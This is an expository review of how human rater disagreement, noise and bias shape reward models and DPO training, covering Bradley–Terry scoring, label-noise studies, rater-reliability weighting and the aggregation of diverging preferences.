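The paper's most quoted result is that leaving out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency by comparing how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of that rater's prompts. They did not use repeated items. They split the raters at the median, and the more consistent half scored prompts 13 points higher for harm on average, so removing the other half makes the panel stricter.

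The stricter panel is not necessarily more accurate. Prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are, so a rater who distinguishes carefully between them can look less consistent than one who condemns them all. The 18.6% figure is also uncertain. In the simulation the paper describes in detail, with five raters sampled for each prompt, 17 verdicts flipped when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues do not show how they got the figure from these counts, and they leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model.

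The researchers argue that inattention does not explain the inconsistencies, which persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and type of content. They also found no separate group of bad raters to dismiss. Inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person, and age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of it. They accept that better statistical models of noise exist, but argue against relying on them because different problems need different remedies. In their view, non-attitudes, where the rater has no real opinion, should be excluded, while constructed preferences, which are formed in the course of answering, call for a better question. They add that noise which leans towards leniency will not average out. They concede that nobody yet knows whether the effects are rare in ordinary training data or make little difference to finished models.

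Measuring each rater's consistency would not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. On a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. Stiennon and colleagues ran a cheaper check on their raters as a group. They included comparisons between a model's summary and a human one in most batches to see whether the preference rate drifted, and it stayed roughly constant.

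If one rater always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "emotionally supportive", both will look reliable when they judge the same responses again, even though they disagree with each other. Their disagreement may come from a vague instruction or from a real difference in values, and these call for different remedies.

### Raters who cheat or give up

Consistency checks assume that a person is making the judgement. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 404 Media, 22 September 2026) reports that several contractors working on OpenAI's models were fired for having AI do the work. One contractor said that this happens "all the time" and that, among thousands of contractors, "there are tons that have been caught". A contractor who had been caught described needing "a little boost" and feeling "no joy in the work". Mercor, which supplied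 two of the people Cox interviewed, said that its contracts forbid using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. All the contractors spoke anonymously, and nobody gave a count, so the scale of the problem is unknown.

The people who check this work look for repetitive vocabulary, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. Their instructions forbid them to use AI-detection software, on the grounds that it is unreliable, or to explain their suspicions to the rater, who could then hide the signs.

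Another contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, described either choosing responses at random or picking the worst one as sabotage. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating the same prompts.

Agreement rates would expose some of this behaviour. Among raters like those in the worked example, who agree on 73 of 100 pairs, someone choosing at random would match a colleague on about 50. Someone who reversed every honest choice would match on about 27 and would stand out quickly. A rater who pastes in an AI's verdict might match colleagues as well as an honest rater. If several raters consulted the same AI, they would agree more often but share its mistakes, so the agreement rate would rise as the data got worse.

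Measuring how consistently raters judge requires several people to judge the same items. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10–20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool for this purpose, but most of their comparisons had only one rater.

### How many raters an item needs

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology have studied this question for evaluation, where the aim is to find the better of two models. *Forest vs Tree*, by Pandita, Korn and colleagues, reports the work in full, and Korn and Welty (2026) describe it in *Building better AI benchmarks*. The team built a simulator from real datasets on subjective questions, including 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity and 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety by 123 people. They simulated two models that differed in quality, then varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters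 per item from 1 to 500 to see which combinations detected the difference reliably.

The usual one to five raters per item was often too few, and reliable results often took more than ten. For a given budget, a developer who wants to know how often a model matches the majority view benefits more from adding items than from adding raters. If the spread of opinion matters, such as the difference between a 6–4 split and a 10–0 one, only more raters per item will capture it. With the right balance of items and raters, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough, for instance 100 items with ten raters each.

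Related papers recommend even larger panels for some purposes. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) reports that five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common measures. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for a harsh rater's tendency to be harsh on every item. With that correction, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in one simulation on the safety conversations and from 9 to 20 in another on the toxicity comments.

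But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, rating a set of documents once each gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. The study compared only one rating per document with two, and it measured whether a repeated evaluation would rank the systems in the same order, which does not require knowing how raters' opinions divide on any single item.

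These results do not settle what to do in training, where a reward model learns from many comparisons and can tolerate some wrong ones. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgement per pair to cover more pairs, and excluding the raters with the lowest agreement did not make their reward model more accurate.

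## Turning comparisons into a reward score

A reward model has to give every response a number, but raters mostly choose between two responses. To convert these choices into numbers, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Statisticians also use it to rank sports teams from match results.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Suppose every response has a positive strength *u*, and response A beats response B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. If A is three times as strong as B, raters should choose it three times out of four. The logarithm of the strength, *r* = ln *u*, is easier to work with because it can take any value, and this logarithm is the response's score. Replacing each *u* with *e* to the power *r*, and then dividing top and bottom by A's term, gives

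$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{u_A}{u_A+u_B}=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. The same equation also turns a preference rate *P* into a score gap:

$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

If 75% of raters prefer A, the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10.

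*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions about raters that this equation requires. Each response has one true score for its prompt. A rater perceives that score plus some error, and picks the response that looks better to her. The difference between her two errors follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero. She picks A unless that difference favours B by more than A's true lead, so the probability that she picks A is the logistic function above. Normally distributed errors lead to a similar model, which Thurstone proposed in 1927. The exact shape of the curve matters less than the assumptions that the errors centre on zero and follow the same distribution for every pair, whether the prompt asks for a recipe or for medical advice.

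The model also requires score gaps to add up. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the gap between A and C is 2.20, so A must beat C 90% of the time. Circular choices cannot fit this pattern. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style guide, adds that the model compresses every quality into one number, so a safe but unhelpful response gets a single score that trades safety against helpfulness.

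### Fitting the scores

For a prompt *x*, call the response that the rater chose *y*₊ and the other one *y*₋. The reward model's loss on that comparison, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_{+})-r(x,y_{-})\big)$$

Minimising the average loss is the same as maximising the probability of the raters' choices under the Bradley–Terry model. If two responses have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If their scores differ by 1.10, the loss is 0.29 when the rater chose the higher-scoring response and 1.39 when she chose the other.

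Suppose 100 raters compare A and B, and 75 choose A. The average loss is lowest, at 0.56, when A's score is 1.10 higher than B's. The 25 votes for B keep the gap from growing further. Widening it to 3 would raise the total loss on those votes by more than it lowered the total loss on the other 75, bringing the average to 0.80.

Most pairs are labelled by only one rater, so the data records no disagreement about them. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate that it would take 97 labels to estimate the preference rate for one evenly matched pair to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public ranking of 130 chatbots. Each chatbot in the ranking had taken part in over 26,000 comparisons on average, while each response in a typical reward-model dataset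 appears in only one.

A reward model can still work with such thin data because it calculates scores from features of the text, so what it learns from one pair affects its scores for others. Suppose 100 raters each see a different prompt, with two responses that are alike except that one admits uncertainty, and 75 choose that one. The model can learn to score a response about 1.10 higher for admitting uncertainty, even though only one rater judged each pair. It learns to reward undesirable features in the same way if they tend to appear in the responses raters choose.

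The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every response to that prompt doesn't change it. The data determine the scores only up to a constant, which can differ between prompts. So if a poem scores 4 and a tax answer scores 2, that doesn't show that the poem is better. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero. The constant does no harm in training, because the policy only divides probability among responses to the same prompt.

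### Random mistakes and shared leanings

Suppose 10% of labels come out reversed at random, perhaps because raters click the wrong button. With a true preference rate *p* and a flip rate ε, the observed rate is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

For a true rate of 75%, this gives 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%. The gap shrinks from 1.10 to ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85, but A still scores higher, as it would at any flip rate below 50%.

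Collecting more data can compensate for much of this damage. A flip rate of ε multiplies the distance between the preference rate and 50% by 1 − 2ε, so for closely matched responses a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons to find the better one with the same confidence. That is about 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%. However, more data will not restore the gaps between scores, and large gaps shrink most. If careful raters would prefer a sound answer to a dangerous one 99% of the time, the gap should be 4.60, but reversing 10% of labels reduces it to 2.11.

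Collecting more comparisons does not correct a bias that raters share. Suppose they choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time. The reward model then learns a bonus for length of ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41, although the true gap is zero. With 100 comparisons, the measured rate will probably fall between 50% and 70%. With 10,000, it will probably fall between 59% and 61%, which gives a more precise estimate of the same false bonus.

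The bonus can also reverse the order of two responses. If a short response would win 55% of the time on merit, its score should be 0.20 higher than the longer one's. The longer response's bonus of 0.41 instead puts the short one 0.20 behind, so the reward model scores the worse response higher. Majority voting makes this bias worse. If three raters each independently lean 60–40 towards length, their majority picks the longer response about 65% of the time, and a reward model trained on the majority labels learns a bonus of 0.61.

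In Sun and colleagues' terms, errors that favour length do not average to zero, and the loss cannot separate their average from the true score. Length is a well-studied example, but not the only one. In a human study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that raters' beliefs about what a system can do affect which of its behaviours they prefer. If most raters hold the same mistaken belief, their errors will be biased in the same direction.

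### Training the policy directly on comparisons

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It starts from the objective in the background section, which rewards a high score and penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point π₀. For any reward *r*, the policy that does best on that objective is

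$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{0}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each response's starting probability grows or shrinks according to its reward, and β controls how strongly. *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoid the calculation by solving the equation for the reward:

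$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is one of the constants that have no effect on a comparison. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels it, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y_{+}\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y_{-}\mid x)}\right)$$

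The developer can calculate everything in this loss from the policy and its starting version. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and makes larger adjustments for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO matched or exceeded the quality of PPO-based training in summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO is also simpler to run, because the developer does not have to generate new responses during training.

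DPO makes the same assumptions as a reward model because it fits the same Bradley–Terry equation to the same comparisons. With β at 0.5, a 75% preference for A makes A nine times as probable relative to B as it was before training. With 10% of labels reversed at random, the factor drops to 5.4, much as if the developer had chosen a larger β. The false bonus for length makes the longer of two equally good responses 2.25 times as probable relative to the shorter as before. A reversed label can also have an outsized effect when the policy already ranks a clear pair correctly, because DPO then treats the pair as a serious mistake and pushes the policy hard in the wrong direction.

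### Measured effects of wrong labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used a simulation to measure how much wrong labels matter. They trained a large reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the true reward. A smaller language model generated eight responses to each prompt, grouped into four pairs. The team labeled the higher-scoring response in each pair as the winner, then corrupted between 5% and 50% of these labels before training the smaller model with DPO. They then counted how often the large reward model scored the trained model's responses higher than those from before training.

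When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each extra 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped with 45% of labels wrong but did slight harm with 50% wrong. This steep fall would be expected if labels were flipped at random, since at a flip rate of 45% a developer would need about 100 times as many comparisons as with clean labels.

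The team tried three kinds of noise: flipping preference labels at a fixed rate, flipping them more often when two responses were close in quality, and adding random errors to the scores. At the same overall rate, all three did similar harm. None of them favoured a particular feature such as length, so the experiment shows how well DPO works under random error but provides little evidence about biases that raters share.

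A stronger KL penalty did not help and sometimes made results worse. One likely reason is that random flips already shrink the gaps, and a stronger penalty restricts the policy further. Discarding pairs with close scores worked better. A strict threshold removed over half the data and still improved results for two kinds of noise. It did not help with flips at a fixed rate, which affected clear pairs as often as close ones. However, Gao and colleagues calculated closeness from the scores they had defined as true, which a real developer does not have.

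They also cite work in which 19–37% of crowd workers' preferences were wrong when checked against a more trusted standard. If those errors were random, most datasets would fall where the curve slopes gently. But some of the disagreement comes from leanings that raters share or from real differences of opinion, and the curve does not apply to either.

Much of the later research still uses random flips. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reversed 40% of the labels in a public dataset and found that a noise-resistant variant, Dr. DPO, predicted preferences correctly 58.8% of the time, down from 66.2% with no added flips. The original dataset already contained its raters' mistakes, so the 66.2% is not a result for clean data. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) again tests flip rates of 0%, 20% and 40%.

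Xu, Ye and colleagues argue in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2026) that a fixed error rate is unrealistic because the chance of a mistake depends on what the rater is reading. Their method estimates a separate flip probability for each pair, using the responses' length, how predictable they are to the language model, and their implied rewards. The length measures are the average length of the two responses and the size of the difference between them, which are the same whichever response wins. The method can therefore learn that raters make more mistakes when responses are long, but not that they tend to favour the longer one.

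### Training only on pairs that raters agree about

If disagreement signals error, a developer might drop the pairs raters disagree on. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) tested this at Apple with a simulated robot learning to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips. The researchers trained reward models on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, 100 random pairs, or the 100 pairs with the lowest agreement. The table shows how well the resulting policies performed, where 1 matches a policy trained on the task's real scoring rule.

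| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 that raters agreed on most | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 that raters agreed on least | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The high-agreement pairs did worse than random ones in two tasks, and their small lead in the third was within the normal variation between runs. The low-agreement pairs did worst in all three. Perhaps the reward model learns little from pairs that everyone agrees on because they are too easy, while the most disputed pairs contain too much noise. The test covers only the first round of feedback, and because only 173 pairs were usable, 27 appeared in both the high- and low-agreement groups.

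Agreement among raters was also a poor guide to quality across training as a whole. Fleiss's kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, yet after the last round the policies trained on human labels fell behind those trained on artificial labels that followed the real scoring rule. In the standing task, they scored 0.61, compared with 0.96 for the policies trained on artificial labels. One policy that people had trained to walk was running, with both feet off the ground in one frame.

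Lin and colleagues got a better result from filtering in experiments on language models. They trained a reward model on all their data, kept the pairs with the largest score gaps, and trained a new reward model on those. Reward models trained this way were more accurate by a measure based on their own predicted probabilities, and the policies trained with them did better when GPT-4 judged their responses. GPT-4 agreed with the original human label on 83% of the pairs in the fifth with the largest score gaps, but on less than half of those in the fifth with the smallest.

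Metcalf and colleagues filtered pairs by agreement among people, while Lin and colleagues used a reward model's confidence. The second method may remove more mislabelled pairs. But if the first reward model has wrongly learned to reward length, a long response paired with a short one will tend to have a large score gap, and the filter will favour the pairs in which the bias is strongest.

### Estimating each rater's accuracy

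A developer can also give more weight to raters who seem accurate, instead of dropping pairs. But the developer can't measure accuracy without the right answers, or find the right answers without knowing which raters to trust. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed guessing one, using it to estimate the other, and repeating until both estimates stop changing. Statisticians call this approach expectation–maximisation.

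Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply it to DPO and similar methods:

1. Assume at first that every rater is right 90% of the time.
2. For each label, take the policy's current estimate *p* that the rater's choice is the better response, and combine it with her estimated accuracy η to get the probability *w* that the label is correct:

$$w=\frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

3. Train the policy towards *w*, where ordinary DPO would train it towards certainty.
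4. Move each rater's estimated accuracy towards the average *w* of her labels, and return to step 2.

Suppose a rater with an estimated accuracy of 90% chooses A. If the policy rates A and B equally, her label has a 90% chance of being correct. If the policy gives A only a 5% chance of being better, the label's chance of being correct falls to 32%, and it has less than a third of the effect on the policy that it would have in ordinary DPO. With the same policy, a label from a rater with an estimated accuracy of 60% has only a 7% chance of being correct.

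This method can work with one label per pair because it checks raters against the policy, so the policy must already be roughly right. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates of rater accuracy converge on the true values if the model's probabilities match the true preference rates. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could give high confidence to wrong labels. In tests with artificially corrupted labels, the estimates stayed close to the real accuracy.

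Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, check raters against one another, so their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), needs several raters for each pair:

1. Record each vote as A, B or a tie.
2. Estimate the probability of each possible true answer for every pair from all the votes on it.
3. Build an error table for each rater, showing how often she votes A, B or tie when each of those is the likely truth. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.
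4. Drop the pairs whose most likely answer is a tie.
5. Train on the rest, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

One accurate rater's choice can be stronger evidence than the opposite choice of two less accurate raters. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. Suppose also that there are no ties and that responses A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes. The first rater chooses A and the others choose B. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better, so the chance that A is better is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80%.

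Both teams tested their models on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. The table shows the percentage of wins, corrected for answer length.

| Method and training data | Model | DPO alone | With reliability weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO, no rater identities | Mistral-7B | 28.5 | 35.5 |
| RE-PO, no rater identities | Llama-3-8B | 40.8 | 44.1 |
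| RE-PO, MultiPref (227 raters) | Mistral-7B | 28.8 | 31.8 |
| RE-PO, MultiPref (227 raters) | Llama-3-8B | 36.7 | 41.1 |
| RGPO, MultiPref (227 raters) | Llama-3-8B | 35.6 | 38.3 |
| RGPO, MultiPref (227 raters) | Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8 | 52.0 |
| RGPO, HelpSteer2 | Llama-3-8B | 28.8 | 31.8 |
| RGPO, HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3 | 46.4 |

The improvements are consistent but mostly modest. The largest, 7 points, depends on tuning. When Cao and colleagues started from an accuracy of 55%, 75% or 99% instead of 90%, the score was about 31, still above ordinary DPO. That run also treated all the labels as if one rater had given them, so the gain came from discounting individual labels rather than from telling good raters from bad ones. Label smoothing, a simpler method that treats every label as slightly uncertain, beat RE-PO in two of eight comparisons.

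RGPO's results on HelpSteer2 are weaker than they look. Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.1 before this training, so training on the comparisons lowered its score, and RGPO recovered only part of the loss. HelpSteer2 also doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each judgement's position in the data instead. On a second test, Arena-Hard, RGPO raised Llama-3-8B's score from 43.7% to 46.6% when trained on MultiPref, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 78.2% to 77.1%.

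Much of RGPO's benefit seems to come from deciding which pairs have a clear winner. A simple average of the votes produced ties in 12% of MultiPref pairs, while RGPO classified 29% as ties and dropped them. RGPO raised Llama-3-8B's score from 35.6 to 38.3. Without the extra weight for agreement, the score was still 37.5, but with that weight and without the accuracy estimates, it was only 35.8.

RGPO multiplies the raters' probabilities together, which assumes that one rater's mistakes don't make another's more likely. Suppose three of five raters always choose the longer response and the other two judge carefully. The three agree with each other, so their estimated accuracy rises and their votes count for more in the next round, while the two careful raters start to look unreliable. Similarly, if the policy already favours long responses, RE-PO will discount labels that favour short ones.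 To detect these errors, a developer needs evidence from outside the raters' comparisons, such as pairs that experts have checked.

Raters whose values differ from the majority's can also look inaccurate. Huang and colleagues write that the preference they infer is a statistical summary and not meant to impose a single correct answer, but RGPO still trains the policy towards one winner in every pair it keeps.

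## Combining the judgements of people who want different things

The methods in the previous section treat disagreement between raters as a sign that somebody made a mistake. But careful raters can also disagree because they want different things. If 60% of raters choose response A and 40% choose B, A may be better and 40% of the raters may have made a mistake, or the raters may belong to two groups with different needs. The reward model gives A the higher score in both cases.

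### A slight preference against a strong one

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American high-school students on college admissions. The company asks users which responses they find helpful. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This is slightly better for most users, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

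Suppose 60% of users are well off, response A leaves out the grant, and response B mentions it. The table gives made-up values, from 0 to 1, for how much each response benefits each group.

| Users | Share | Benefit of A | Benefit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-off | 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Low-income | 40% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.66 |

If everyone chooses the response that benefits them more, A wins 60% of comparisons, although B does more good on average. A comparison records which response somebody preferred, but not by how much.

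The outcome changes if people choose less consistently when they care less. Suppose the well-off users barely notice the difference and choose A only 61% of the time, while the low-income users choose B 98% of the time. A then wins about 37% of all comparisons, and the reward model correctly scores B higher. A would win overall only if the well-off users chose it more than about 82% of the time. They might well do so, because people can be very consistent about things that matter little to them. Someone who finds a paragraph on grants mildly irrelevant may pick the response without it every time.

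### Why pooled comparisons amount to a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's income or the instructions she followed. They prove that a reward model trained on comparisons pooled across hidden contexts ranks responses by their Borda count. In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. A response's equivalent score is its average win rate against the other responses.

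Training produces this order because it adjusts each response's score until the average win rate predicted from the scores matches the response's average win rate in the data. A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so the scores must rank responses in the same order as the win rates. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score, conditions that real projects meet only roughly.

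With two responses, a Borda count is a majority vote. If we add a third response, C, which mentions the grant but gives the wrong deadline, the well-off users rank them A, B, C, and the low-income users rank them B, C, A. If everyone chooses by these rankings, A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time, but everyone prefers it to C, so it averages 70% and gets the highest score.

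Adding a response that nobody ranked first has changed the winner from A to B. Voting theorists have long known that Borda can reject an option that beats every other one head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that RLHF inherits this defect. In this example, the change favours the response with the higher average benefit, but a different third response could have the opposite effect. Developers therefore influence which response wins when they choose which ones raters see.

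The Borda rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the well-off users falsely rank C above B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%.

If hidden differences scatter people's valuations in the same way for every response, as random noise would, pooled scores generally still rank responses by average benefit. The ranking can be wrong when a difference matters much more for some responses than for others, as income does for advice about grants. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. They also warn against giving strong preferences full weight, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

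### How far training can fall short of average benefit

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the shortfall can be. They divide the highest average benefit any permitted policy could give by the average benefit of the policy a method produces. The method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take across all possible populations. If the distortion is 2, people could get only half the average benefit available.

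They assume that each person values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses according to her own Bradley–Terry model, so that she chooses more consistently when the difference matters more to her. If *u* is her benefit from a response and *s* measures how closely her choices follow her benefit, she picks A over B with probability σ(*s*(*u*_A − *u*_B)). They also consider one prompt at a time, and their main results assume unlimited comparisons. When each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

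$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

If somebody would pick the worst possible response over the best one in 1% of comparisons, *s* is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34. The limit has this value because strong preferences show up too weakly in the data. When two responses are almost equally good for somebody, an extra 0.01 of benefit makes her about 1.15 percentage points more likely to choose the better one. When the difference is as large as possible, she chooses the better one 99% of the time, which is 49 points above chance, or only 0.49 points for each 0.01 of benefit. Weak preferences therefore count about 2.34 times as much as the strongest ones, relative to the benefit at stake. A large group with trivial preferences can cancel out a small group with urgent ones, so that every comparison splits evenly and the data don't show which response the small group needs.

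RLHF and DPO do worse than this limit. Without a KL penalty and with *s* at 4.6, their distortion is more than 2.34 but at most about 5.5. When the policy has to stay close to its starting point, their distortion can grow exponentially with *s*. Suppose raters mostly compared A and B with C, a popular response that the starting policy almost never gives. The scores of A and B then depend mainly on how often raters preferred each to C, and B can score higher even though A benefits people far more on average. The policy can't move far enough to give C, so it ends up giving B.

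Developers reduce this risk when they have raters compare responses from the model in training, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do in that case. Their bounds describe populations constructed to make a method fail, and they measured no real models. They also acknowledge that a high average can still leave some people badly served.

### Evidence on who rates and what changes

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, studied how much preferences vary in practice. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, often about controversial subjects such as abortion. For each opening prompt, they scored replies from up to four models.

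The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral 7B placed seven positions higher among participants in Africa, Llama 7B seven lower in Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 four lower in the United States. Rankings also varied a good deal between random samples of 100 people, so some of these regional differences may be due to chance. But preferences still differed among people who entered the same prompt, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists.

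Kirk and colleagues then simulated panels that each chose one model for everybody. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. Panels of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the US population on average than representative panels of 100, but their choices were worse for non-white people. In the US sample, participants chose even the most popular model's reply over the others on screen only 45% of the time.

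PRISM compared finished models, so it does not show what happens when a developer trains on different people's ratings. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested that with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated responses to prompts about gender. In the study's statistical model, men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

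The team then used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberal or White participants' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservative or Black participants' ratings. The differences were three to five percentage points. But GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and its scores for emotional awareness may match one group's judgements more closely than another's. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the choice of raters changes a model, but it can't show which group's model is better.

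Group membership was also a poor predictor of an individual's opinion. Within each group, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was only 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity ratings.

How the team combined conflicting ratings had a larger effect than the choice of group. On the study's scale, toxicity fell by 0.242 when the team trained on every rating, 0.229 when it used the average rating, 0.158 when it used the majority's rating, and 0.039 when it kept only responses on which all raters agreed. Much of the last result is probably due to lost data, because raters disagreed in about 85% of cases. Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement makes models safer, but averaging merges dissenting views into a single number and did almost as well as keeping every rating. The results better support taking the strength of each rating into account than preserving disagreement.

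In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a mistake to look for one best response. For example, a model asked when Malaysia became independent could answer 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. The study had twenty Malaysian participants and 107 prompts, each with three responses. Three participants judged each prompt's responses and could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses each had the support of two or more of the three people.

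That figure is less striking than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of everything they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more accepted responses. The participants' written reasons are better evidence for several valid points of view. Chua and colleagues also did not train a reward model. A reward model could score two acceptable responses almost equally, so a policy trained on those scores would not necessarily stop producing the lower-scored one.

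### Three accounts of what a rating is for

When raters disagree, a developer can correct the disagreement, record it or follow the majority, and which it should do depends on why it asked them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three purposes.

On the extension account, raters apply the developer's own judgement to cases it has no time to review. On the evidence account, they tell the developer something it doesn't know, either a fact or what a community thinks. On the authority account, a representative panel decides how the model should behave, and the developer has a reason to comply even if it disagrees. Suppose 60% of raters call a response acceptable and 40% call it offensive.

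| Account | Meaning of the 60–40 split | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Some raters have misjudged what the developer wants | Check the ratings against its own and overrule those that differ |
| Evidence about a fact | Some raters are wrong | Look for better-informed raters; a majority verdict may be enough |
| Evidence about a community | The community is divided | Record the proportions |
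| Authority | The panel has to settle the matter | Follow a fair procedure and accept the result |

Coyne thinks different questions call for different accounts. Extension suits questions of style, because the developer can decide whether its model sounds excited or neutral. Whether a medicine dose is correct is a question of fact, and whether song lyrics are offensive is a question about a community's standards. He favours authority for political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. There is a fact about who won, but refusing to state it raises a question of democratic legitimacy.

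InstructGPT mostly fits the extension account. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they screened raters for agreement with their own judgements. The same screening would make a panel less representative of the public, because it would remove the people most likely to disagree with the developer. High agreement between raters is a good sign on the extension account, but it doesn't show that a panel is representative. Coyne warns that a developer might present its model as the public's choice while keeping control of the result, and so appear to pass on responsibility that it still holds.

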